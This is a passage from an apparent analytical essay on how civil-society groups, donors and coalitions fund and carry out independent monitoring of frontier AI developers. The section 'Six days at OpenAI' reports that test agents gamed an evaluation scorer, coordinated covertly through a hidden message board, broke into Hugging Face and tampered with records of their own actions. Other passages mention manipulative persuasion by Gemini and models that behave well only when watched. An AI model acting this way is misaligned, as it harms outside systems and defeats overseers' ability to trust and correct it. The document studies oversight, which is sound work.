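Legislators can also let another state try a law first. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) describes governments that know how left-wing or right-wing a new policy is, but not how well it works. A government that tries the policy risks failure, while others can watch and learn. When governments can learn from each other, fewer of them are willing to go first. A series of similar laws doesn't prove that this learning took place, because in the model governments that learn only from their own experience can produce the same pattern.

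California's influence on New York is easier to establish. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December, she had agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and she publicly described it as building on California's framework. New York's legislature enacted the amendments in 2026.

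SB 53 was not yet in force when Hochul signed New York's bill, so nobody could know whether developers would comply with California's law or whether their reports would be useful. Copying saved drafting time and spared companies from having to follow two very different sets of rules, but if California's definitions miss an important danger, New York's may miss it too. New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter, and comparing the two states' reports could show whether that makes them less complete.

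Even when results are available, some officials may ignore them. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017) offered American municipal officials the chance to learn more about other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies. Officials ideologically predisposed against a policy were less willing to learn about it, but became more willing when the researchers emphasised that it had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it. A legislator who dislikes AI regulation may therefore ignore California's results, however easy they are to obtain, rather than free-ride on them.

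### How much do legislators need to understand?

Legislators have often regulated technologies that few of them understood. Members of Congress did not have to master railway engineering to pass the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required American railways to charge reasonable rates and created a commission to enforce this. Congress later relied on specialised regulators to license nuclear power stations. One could argue from these examples that legislators only need to know which outcomes they want to prevent, and that leaving the technical work to an agency is a sensible division of labour.

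The division of labour worked less well for financial derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. In 2000 Congress exempted many privately traded derivatives from regulation. Eight years later, losses on such contracts helped bring the insurer AIG close to collapse, and the US government had to rescue it. Unlike a farmer who knew what a railway had charged him to ship grain, people outside AIG could not see how much it might owe, so they had no reason to raise the alarm in time.

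Frontier AI has both kinds of problem. Customers can complain about a chatbot that gives them bad medical advice, as the farmer could about his freight bill, but not about an in-house model they don't know exists. For hidden problems like this, legislators can do without technical mastery only if an agency has the right to inspect the company and enough skilled staff to understand what it finds.

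Legislators still have to delegate much of the learning, as California's SB 53 shows. The law defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that could miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. It therefore directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the law's definitions.

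## How much monitoring do civil-society groups do?

Civil-society groups already do some of the technical work that legislators delegate. A few test models, occasionally from inside a developer's offices, and several more compare what the companies publish. These are the best known:

| Organisation | What it produces | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests of what AI agents can do alone, reviews of companies' risk reports, incident investigations | Released models, and internal models and data when a developer agrees |
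| Apollo Research | Tests of whether models deceive the people who use or train them | Released models, and some models before release |
| Transluce | Tools for examining how models behave, and studies that use them | Released models, and some models before release |
| Epoch AI | Figures on computing power, data centres and models' abilities | Public records, satellite images, its own tests |
| Future of Life Institute | The AI Safety Index, which grades companies | Published material and a questionnaire |
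| SaferAI | Ratings of companies' risk management | Published material |
| The Midas Project | Records of whether companies keep their promises | Published material |
| AI Lab Watch | Scores for companies' safety practices | Published material |

### Grading what companies publish

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, produces the AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence about each company from the company's documents, press reports, test results and answers to a questionnaire. Outside experts then grade the company from A to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In July 2025 Anthropic got the highest overall grade of the seven companies, a C+. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling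 systems much more capable than today's.

A voter or journalist can read the index in a minute, but its grades can only be as good as the evidence behind them. A company that tests carefully but publishes little may get a worse grade than one that writes well about mediocre tests. The institute also called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so a company with a bad grade can question the institute's neutrality.

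SaferAI published its own ratings in the same month. Like the index, it ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but it placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the index placed Google DeepMind well ahead. Someone who read only one of them would have been too confident in the order, so the second rating had some value despite the overlap.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. He also set up AI Safety Claims Analysis, which checks whether companies' test results support their safety claims. He resembles the enthusiasts in Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo's experiments, who act regardless of what they expect others to do. A project like this costs very little, but it ends when its author moves on.

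The Midas Project runs several websites, including one that tracks the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Its work is inexpensive but carries some risk. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed it as part of the company's defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. A small charity has to find time and legal help to answer a subpoena.

Journalists report facts that no company would put in its own documents. In May 2024, for example, the American news site Vox broke the story about OpenAI's employee exit agreements. Specialist newsletters cover subjects too narrow for most newspapers. Transformer, for instance, covered government testing in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

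### METR and its donors

In 2022, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started what became METR as part of another non-profit, according to Business Standard. METR is best known for measuring the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how many hours a skilled person would need to do them.

METR's income has grown quickly. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR announced about $17 million from a fund that pools money from large donors. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to its tax filing, and that in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. Comparing the 2024 contributions with the 2026 commitments exaggerates the growth somewhat, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years.

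METR lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Refusing these donations protects METR's independence, but it excludes donors who understand the work and can often afford to fund it.

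### Six days at OpenAI

By late July 2026, the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but not why. METR's investigation shows that much of the explanation was available only inside the company.

On 29 July OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, how they reasoned, whether they had worked together and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, then went to OpenAI's offices, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

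The investigators had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down, and which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators returned on 5 August to ask how OpenAI had chosen the data and to run more experiments. They pointed out that their evidence was incomplete, and on 15 August OpenAI invited them back for another two days and gave them a much larger set. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, and used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free to analyse the material.

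The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated, but some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a system OpenAI used to supply them with software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

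METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, although METR found only small trials of this.

Hugging Face could see the intrusion on its own servers, but not the message board, the impossible tasks or the agents' reasoning. Without these, an expert might well have guessed that the agents were stealing the answers. Testing released models would not have corrected this mistake, because about 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

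The investigators could not question that model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except in the cases METR marks.

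The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR found no case of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

The agreement did not cover several important questions, including how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR thinks an investigation that covered such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents had used similar message boards during training since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems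 continued after 13 July, but the agreement covered neither.

### What longer access adds

Later in 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also judged that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration.

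Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the evidence included test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 percent of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent from the published version, so although anyone can use METR's conclusion for free, only Anthropic and METR can check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this problem but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

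METR also studies, from outside the developers, model abilities that are useful for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is based on evaluations of public models, which another group with enough skill and money could also run. But such tests miss internal models that are ahead of the public ones.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. METR may publish without permission, subject to limited redactions. It was the only organisation with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels. At the lowest, evaluators such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio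 carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish them.

### Watched closely, or hardly at all

The most closely watched developers are the ones that cooperate. In METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation lists 22 risk assessments published between March 2023 and late September 2026, and marks whether the company took part:

| Subject of the assessment | Number | Company took part |
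|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic only | 7 | 7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba | 3 | 0 |

Google and Meta appear only in a joint report from May 2026. For that report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies, as it told donors in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small operation without human permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it. No assessment on the list is devoted to xAI, although it has let METR use its models.

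Other organisations fill some of these gaps, so the list does not measure total coverage. But it suggests that which developers get studied depends partly on which ones invite investigators. If coverage of the industry is a weakest-link good, meaning it is only as good as the coverage of the least-studied developer, a tenth study of OpenAI may be worth less than a first thorough study of xAI. Donors could not secure that study with money alone, because xAI would have to give the investigators access.

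Groups that grade published documents repeat each other's work more. The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and Wan and colleagues' transparency index have all scored several of the same companies. This looks like the repeated work in the volunteer's dilemma. However, the groups measure different things, and together they cost much less than an investigation inside a company. Merging them would save little money and probably would not free anyone with the skills to analyse a thousand transcripts.

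### Is too little being spent?

CNBC contrasts these small evaluators with leading developers that have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. METR's $71 million is well under 1 percent of such sums, but that ratio does not show under-investment in monitoring. Much of the developers' money goes on chips and electricity, and doubling that spending would not mean outsiders needed twice as many investigators. There is under-investment if the next test or investigation would be worth more to everyone than it costs.

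The better evidence is about specific projects. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, says that the European AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity, and that private non-profits are helping. A $500,000 grant pays FAR.AI, a research non-profit, to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. In earlier tests, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly to do so. Another $200,000 pays Apart Research to run manipulation tests for six months.

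The EU could easily afford $700,000, and its population would benefit from the results. If its officials held back because they expected charities to step in, the EU was free-riding on private donors. Slow budgeting and recruitment may have delayed them instead. Either way, small grants were paying for information that a public authority needed, which suggests that earlier spending was too low. However, Founders Pledge was appealing for donations, so it had a reason to emphasise the need.

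An evaluator quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that to test responsibly whether models can exploit serious unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before salaries. This may be a valuable test that no single group will fund. But buying flaws also supports the market where hostile governments shop for them, and that harm has to be weighed against the test's value.

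Private investors fund testing when customers will buy the results. Vals AI, a company that measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million, according to CNBC. A law firm keeps most of the benefit of choosing the right model, so it will pay to find out which model that is. Evidence about whether a model might help destroy a power grid benefits millions of people who are not customers, so it depends much more on funding from donors and governments. This fits the theory of public goods, although one company is a small sample.

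### Money, staff or access?

METR's main obstacle seems to be hiring rather than free-riding donors, so more money may not quickly buy more monitoring. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire because of a shortage of talent, not money, as Business Standard reports. METR had about 35 employees at the time and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. It has since grown, but still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC. Even if METR paid 50 people its highest advertised salary, the new commitments would cover their pay for almost three years.

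Money and talent are not entirely separate constraints, though. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an appeal to donors, described finding excellent staff as the central constraint, but added that fundraising limited recruitment because AI companies pay so much. METR's progress report for March to June 2026 was more positive, and credited several good hires to donors and strong interest from candidates. Higher salaries can attract people who would otherwise have joined a developer, but they can also draw staff from other monitoring groups, which hardly changes the total amount of monitoring.

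Better access makes the shortage of staff worse, because developers could grant access faster than outside groups can find people to use it. METR's six people at Anthropic are more than a tenth of its staff. Teams of the same size at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would bring the total to 30, leaving METR few people for anything else.

At OpenAI, access mattered more than money. The three investigators spent six days on the premises, and OpenAI provided free computing worth about 3 percent of all the contributions METR received in 2024. Doubling the number of METR's donors would not have changed the dates OpenAI chose or the questions it excluded. More investigators could have read more of the transcripts themselves, but only because OpenAI had agreed to share them.

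Free-riding by donors looks like the least important of the three problems for METR in 2026, but it may matter more for smaller groups. AI Lab Watch, for example, doesn't need access to anything secret, and a modest grant could pay a second person to keep it going. METR may also have had less money when it was younger, which would help explain why so few people have experience in this work now.

### What depends on a few large donors

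Large donors can overcome free-riding because some of them care enough about the result to pay for it alone. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the fellowships in Congress. Including earlier grants since March 2025, the foundation gave Epoch AI at least $34.6 million. The money supports work that anyone can use, including a public tracker of data centres. The Future of Life Institute got much of its wealth from a single gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated tokens that the institute sold for about $665 million.

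These gifts would be hard to explain if everybody waited for somebody else to pay. METR's funding record is also evidence against a simple version of free-riding, in which each donor cuts back as soon as another gives. Two years after the Audacious Project's $17 million, others committed far more. But AI had become more capable and prominent by then, which gave donors new reasons to give, and some might have given even more without the earlier grants.

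A donor who pays alone still has no reason to buy the efficient amount of monitoring, unless she values the benefit to everyone else as much as her own. Galeotti and Goyal's specialists stop gathering information once they have enough for themselves. A philanthropist who cares about all of humanity comes closer to Samuelson's ideal buyer, but she still chooses which problems to work on. A donor motivated by fear of an AI catastrophe may pay for tests of autonomous agents and leave it to others to test for bad medical advice.

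The groups also become fragile if one donor pays for most of their work. A fall in the price of a few shares, or a change of mind by one family, could end projects that many people rely on. METR says in *Why donate?* that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. That range is harder to attract if small donors think the large foundations already give enough. A large gift can then fund work that free-riding had left unfunded, but also encourage small donors to free-ride on it.

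### Who will pay for reporting?

News organisations that depend on subscriptions and advertising face a different threat, from AI products. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, start from the fact that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Producers can still earn a living because copyright protects their words and because finding and extracting the facts in a long document takes effort. AI systems remove much of that effort, since a reader can ask a chatbot what an investigation found, and it can restate the facts without copying the article.

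Vincent and colleagues argue that the public may value reporting as much as before while the people who produce it earn less, so they produce less of it. In their view, powerful companies can still profit because they can collect information on a large scale and keep some of it secret. They therefore want journalists, researchers and other producers to bargain jointly with AI companies over payment and terms of use, and they ask governments to make clear that competition law allows this.

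The paper states a position and does not measure how much income journalists have lost to AI. Its argument also applies less to monitoring groups that are funded by donations. METR wants people to use its findings without paying, and an accurate AI summary of a METR report may do more good than harm. But these groups rely on reporters to publicize their findings and to uncover things that no test of a model would reveal, such as OpenAI's exit agreements.

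Joint bargaining has its own free-riding problem. If most publishers hold out for a better price, each can gain by making a separate deal, and an AI company needs only one source for a fact that all of them have reported. A publisher that is paid may also come to depend on a company its reporters are supposed to investigate. Vox's parent company, Vox Media, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI within two weeks of Vox's story about OpenAI's exit agreements.

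## Why could a large coalition monitor developers more cheaply?

METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for six days, and anyone can read what METR published afterwards. If every group that wanted to understand the attack had sent its own team, the teams would mostly have repeated the same work. Delegated monitoring, in which many parties rely on one agent to monitor for all of them, avoids this repetition, but the parties then need a way to keep the agent honest. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) works out when delegation is worthwhile despite this need, and uses the answer to explain why banks exist.

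### One agent for everybody

Suppose that m people have lent money to the same business, and that finding out how the business is doing costs K. If they all find out separately, they spend m × K. If one agent does it for them, they spend K + D, where D is the delegation cost, the cost of keeping the agent honest. Monitoring also has to be worth paying for, so K + D must not exceed S, the loss that it prevents. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, puts the two conditions together:

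K + D ≤ min[S, m × K].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 civil-society groups want a thorough test of a new AI model. The test costs K = $250,000, and keeping the tester honest costs D = $150,000.

- Apart, they spend 200 × $250,000 = $50 million.
- Together, they spend $250,000 + $150,000 = $400,000, or $2,000 each.

Hardly any of these groups would have spent $250,000 anyway, so they would not get the other $49.6 million back. Similarly, in Diamond's example, 10,000 people lend $100 each and monitoring would cost each of them $200. No one would spend $200 to protect $100, so without a bank there is no monitoring. For a group that values the test at $5,000, the choice is between no test and a test for $2,000.

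A coalition doesn't have to be enormous to get most of the saving:

| Members | Each pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | $200,000 |
| 20 | $20,000 |
| 80 | $5,000 |
| 200 | $2,000 |
| 2,000 | $200 |

Growing from 20 members to 200 saves each existing member $18,000. Growing from 200 to 2,000 saves each only another $1,800, and disagreements about what to test could easily cost members more than that in a coalition of that size. Diamond's formula leaves out such disagreements because his lenders all want the same thing, which is to be repaid. One charity may want tests for bioweapons and another for racial bias, in which case the coalition has to pay for two tests.

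The agent can also overlook things. Two separate agents would cost each of the 200 groups $4,000, still a small fraction of $250,000, so a coalition could afford some duplication. A second agent would also help if the coalition lost the first. Diamond (2022) suggests in his Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*, that when a bank fails, its information about its borrowers is lost, and those borrowers then struggle to get credit elsewhere.

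### What evaluations actually cost

How realistic $250,000 is depends mostly on whether somebody has already written the test. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 on seven popular benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 in 2025 on more than 21,000 runs of AI agents across nine models and nine benchmarks. The other figures below come from the investigation at OpenAI and from the grants and estimates that Founders Pledge and Axios reported.

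| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Running seven existing benchmarks on one model | $2,767 |
| Running nine agent benchmarks on nine models | About $40,000 |
| Six months of manipulation tests by Apart Research | $200,000 |
| FAR.AI's development of new manipulation tests | $500,000 |
| Computing to analyse the transcripts at OpenAI | About $400,000 |
| Ten unpublished software flaws for a hacking test | $500,000 to $1 million |

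All of these figures omit some labor costs. The first two leave out the people who wrote the tests, and the last two leave out salaries. Work other than writing questions can also be expensive. METR collected 563 attempts by human experts to find out how long its HCAST software tasks take a skilled person, and those attempts took more than 1,500 hours. At $100 an hour, that would come to more than $150,000 before anyone had tested a model.

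The formula therefore exaggerates the saving for tests that anyone can reuse. Suppose that $240,000 of the $250,000 is spent on developing the test and $10,000 on running it. If whoever develops the test gives it away, 200 groups can run it for a combined $2.24 million, including development, instead of $50 million. But someone still has to pay the $240,000 before any group can run the test.

The formula understates the case for an agent when the work is done inside a company. OpenAI and Anthropic each let in a handful of people, and neither would do the same for each of 200 groups, however much the groups were willing to spend.

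### Why the agent might be honest

Members of a coalition can't easily tell whether their agent tested a model carefully or wrote a reassuring report after a quick look. Lenders in Diamond's model have the same problem with their bank, and his solution depends on the bank having many borrowers.

In the 1996 example, a business borrows $1 million. It has an 80 percent chance of ending up with $1.4 million and a 20 percent chance of ending up with $1 million, and only the owner sees which. Lenders want $1.05 million back on average. If they don't monitor, they can only threaten to shut the business down whenever it pays less than it promised. In the model, a shutdown destroys everything the business has. Lenders have to carry out the threat whenever the business ends up with only $1 million, so they lose $200,000 on average. A banker who monitors can check whether the business really has only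 $1 million and, if so, accepts that amount instead of shutting it down.

The depositors can't see the bank's books, so they make the same threat against the bank. A bank with only one loan fails whenever its borrower has a bad year, so it leaves nobody better off. A bank with two loans fails only when both borrowers do badly, because one's good year can make up for the other's bad year. If the two businesses are independent, that happens 4 percent of the time. The expected loss from failure falls to $40,000 per loan. The banker also has to earn about $61,000 per loan, because a banker with nothing to lose wouldn't bother to monitor. D is then about $101,000, roughly half of what monitoring saves. (Diamond gives $140,800, which seems to count the losses on both loans against each one.) As the number of independent loans grows, D approaches zero.

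The lower risk of failure depends mostly on the two businesses having their bad years independently. If they always had them together, the two-loan bank would fail 20 percent of the time, like the bank with one loan. With a correlation of one half, it would fail 12 percent of the time. Diamond acknowledges that real borrowers' troubles are correlated, and in his Nobel lecture he names dependence on a single industry as one reason banks fail. In 2008 and 2009, as house prices fell, mortgage defaults became much more correlated. Securities backed by large pools of mortgages had looked safe because of the pooling, but turned out to be far riskier than buyers had expected.

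A monitor of AI developers has no deposits to repay, so the model applies only by analogy. Members could judge the monitor by its record. If every developer had a 20 percent chance of hiding a serious flaw, and a diligent monitor always found it, then a diligent monitor of 100 independent developers would find about 20 flaws and almost never fewer than ten. One that reported only five would look lazy or dishonest. With five developers, a diligent monitor would find nothing about a third of the time, so its members would learn very little from a report of no flaws.

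Frontier developers are few, and their risks are correlated. They train models in similar ways, hire from each other and use many of the same tests. If a test can't detect a model that behaves well only when it is being watched, a monitor relying on that test will miss this behaviour at every company, so clean records at five developers may all reflect the same mistake. Repeated checks of one company with the same method are also correlated, even if the monitor makes many each year. D could therefore be considerably higher than in Diamond's best case, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI.

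### When the testers are the coalition

Diamond starts with many clients who hire one agent. Three other models from the 1980s start with the people who produce the information.

Ramakrishnan and Thakor (1984), in *Information Reliability and a Theory of Financial Intermediation*, ask when such people gain by joining together, given that buyers can't be sure their information is reliable. Paying testers according to how well their findings hold up is one way to reward care, but luck also affects the results. If a careful tester has an 80 percent chance of earning a $50,000 bonus, her pay has a standard deviation of $20,000. If 25 careful testers share their bonuses equally, the standard deviation of each tester's pay falls to $4,000, so they need less compensation for the risk.

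But sharing the bonus weakens each tester's incentive to be careful. If a careless tester has only a 40 percent chance of the bonus, carelessness loses her $20,000 on average when she works alone and $800 when she shares with 24 others. Testers may then free-ride within the coalition, which can undo the benefit of sharing unless they can see each other's work.

Millon and Thakor, in *Moral Hazard and Information Sharing*, find that even when testers dislike risk, spreading it among them doesn't justify an agency unless the agency also lets them share what they learn. This is encouraging for AI, because somebody who has worked out how one company's agents hide their actions has a head start at the next company. The similarity between developers makes the monitor's record harder to judge, which raises D, but it would also make each further investigation cheaper, which lowers K.

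Prescott and Boyd (1985) add in *Financial Intermediary-Coalitions* that such coalitions can be part of an efficient arrangement, not just a way to save on paperwork. In their model, people have private information about their own investment opportunities, and the coalitions that form borrow from and lend to large groups. In AI, developers hold the corresponding private information, so a coalition of only charities and governments leaves out the parties that know most. Including developers, however, creates an obvious conflict of interest.

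### Why groups would still stay outside

Diamond's bank avoids free-riding by paying interest only to depositors, but a monitoring coalition that publishes its reports can have many free-riders, because people who contribute nothing can still read them.

Delegation makes the total bill much smaller, but it doesn't give any group a better reason to pay. Suppose again that the test is worth $5,000 to each of the 200 groups. A group that leaves the coalition saves $2,000 and loses nothing, because the other 199 will still pay for the test at $2,010 each. Other groups can reason the same way until only 80 members remain, each paying $5,000. Departures stop there because one more would make the test cost the rest more than it is worth to them. So the coalition could survive, but its members would gain nothing from it, while the 120 groups outside would gain $5,000 each.

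If the coalition gave its reports only to members, it would sell more subscriptions, but voters and journalists wouldn't see them. Olson's solution is to sell members something else, such as training. The profit could pay for tests, but only as long as no competitor without tests to fund sells the same training for less.

### One member with a large stake

Companies with thousands of small shareholders have the same problem, since each would rather let someone else check on the managers. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (1986), showed that one large shareholder can partly solve it. If better management would raise the company's value by G, a shareholder who owns a share α of the company gains α × G, and monitors when this exceeds the cost of monitoring. The small shareholders benefit without contributing. Of the 456 large American companies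 that Shleifer and Vishny looked at, 354 had a shareholder who owned at least 5 percent.

In the illustration, the test is worth $1 million to everyone combined and costs $400,000, so a member who receives more than 40 percent of the benefit would pay for it alone.

An investor who sees that a company needs monitoring can buy more of its shares and so keep more of the gain from monitoring it, but nobody can buy other people's share of the benefit from avoiding an AI disaster. Large stakes in AI monitoring therefore exist only where a government or donor happens to have them already. Investors can buy large stakes in AI developers, but this gives them a reason to protect the developers' profits, which does not always protect the public.

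A large member of a coalition doesn't have to pay for everything. In *Coordinated Engagements* (2021), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 31 joint campaigns between 2007 and 2017, in which more than 200 investment organisations pressed nearly 1,000 listed companies on environmental and social issues. In some campaigns, a lead investor handled the dialogue with the company, and supporting investors lent their names and the weight of their shareholdings. This arrangement was effective. Investors were more likely to lead when they had more at stake in the company and when it was based in their own country, and campaigns with a domestic leader succeeded more often.

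If a lead member of the AI coalition paid $300,000 of the $400,000, the other 199 would owe about $500 each, which many could approve without a board meeting. But we can't tell from the investor study how much of the success came from having a leader, because investors chose where to lead and may have preferred companies that were likely to listen. Shareholders can also vote against a company's directors, whereas a charity has no vote at OpenAI.

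### Pledges that bind only if others join

An organiser could also ask all 200 groups to pledge $2,000 each and promise to collect the money only if every group pledges. A group could then no longer free-ride on the others. If the other 199 have pledged, its refusal cancels the test, and it loses the $3,000 it would have gained. But a group that expects others to refuse has no reason to pledge.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract. If the campaign fails, the organiser pays a bonus, say $100, to everyone who pledged. Pledging is then the better choice whatever the others do, since it brings $3,000 if they all pledge and $100 if they don't. If everyone sees this, they all pledge and the organiser never has to pay the bonus.

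If the organiser requires all 200 groups to pledge, any one of them can block the plan, even by failing to reply. The organiser could instead require only 150 pledges of $2,667, but then 50 groups could hold back without blocking the plan, and every group would prefer to be one of those 50.

Governments use conditions like this in treaties. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could not take effect until at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. A coalition of governments that needs one particular member, such as the country where most frontier developers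 are based, should expect that member to ask for something in return.

Some groups may stay out of a coalition because they are afraid to be seen in it. An evaluator that depends on developers for access may not want to be one of three names on a critical report, though it would be willing to be one of fifty. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) models a contract for this situation. People sign a statement in private, and an administrator publishes all the names together once enough have signed. If too few sign, nobody outside learns who did.

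The contract has a fixed advantage over speaking openly, which is that nobody gets caught in a coalition that turns out to be small. Against this, signing takes some effort whether or not the campaign succeeds. In Cashman's worked example, the contract helps only slightly. Conditions have to reach 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1 before people join, compared with 0.643 if they have to speak openly. The result also depends on several things being in place:

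- a committed core that signs regardless and could reach the threshold alone in favourable conditions
- a threshold high enough to protect those who sign but low enough to reach
- an administrator whom people trust not to leak the list
- retaliation that hurts each signer less as the list gets longer

The last condition may fail for AI companies. OpenAI's lawyers could subpoena one small charity or several, and a company can refuse access to fifty evaluators almost as easily as to three. Employees are in a stronger position together, since a developer can dismiss one engineer much more easily than half a research team. Cashman suggests collective whistleblowing as a possible use, with a regulator or independent lawyer holding the names. The paper is purely theoretical and concerns people's willingness to be named, so it doesn't show that conditional pledges raise more money.

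### Compulsory contributions

A government can end free-riding by taxing everyone who benefits or by charging the developers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund to which AI companies would contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the company budgets they cite, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Even the lower figure would pay for 25 tests at $400,000 each. Joining would be voluntary, so a developer that stayed out would save its contribution and still benefit from the trust the fund created. Only a law would prevent this, and designing such a levy is a separate problem.

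Compelling members to contribute works better for money than for information. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, model banks that could catch more money launderers by pooling what they know, because each sees only part of the money's route. All the banks benefit from better detection, but each pays for its own investigations and risks revealing its business to rivals, so it is tempted to report less than it knows.

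The model has a minimum viable coalition, the smallest set of banks in which every member does better than it would alone. A smaller coalition collapses. A larger one can also collapse if the banks get no reward for contributing, because each departure makes detection worse for the rest and gives the next bank a reason to leave. Charities that share the cost of a test would break up more slowly, because a departure raises the bill for those that remain but doesn't make the test worse.

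In the paper's simulations, banks working alone achieved 54 percent of the best possible outcome. Compulsory sharing without rewards achieved 56 percent, and sharing with rewards for early and accurate warnings achieved 87 percent. The mandate alone therefore did almost nothing, although the theory allows some forms of sharing to do worse than none. The simulations used invented transactions, and their results may not carry over fully to AI. In money laundering cases, courts eventually establish many of the facts, and a bank that reported honestly can then collect its reward. A developer that warns of a danger which never materialises may have no comparable way to show that its warning was honest. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that forcing developers to pool their safety findings would make them candid about those findings.

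### The boiler owners of Mannheim

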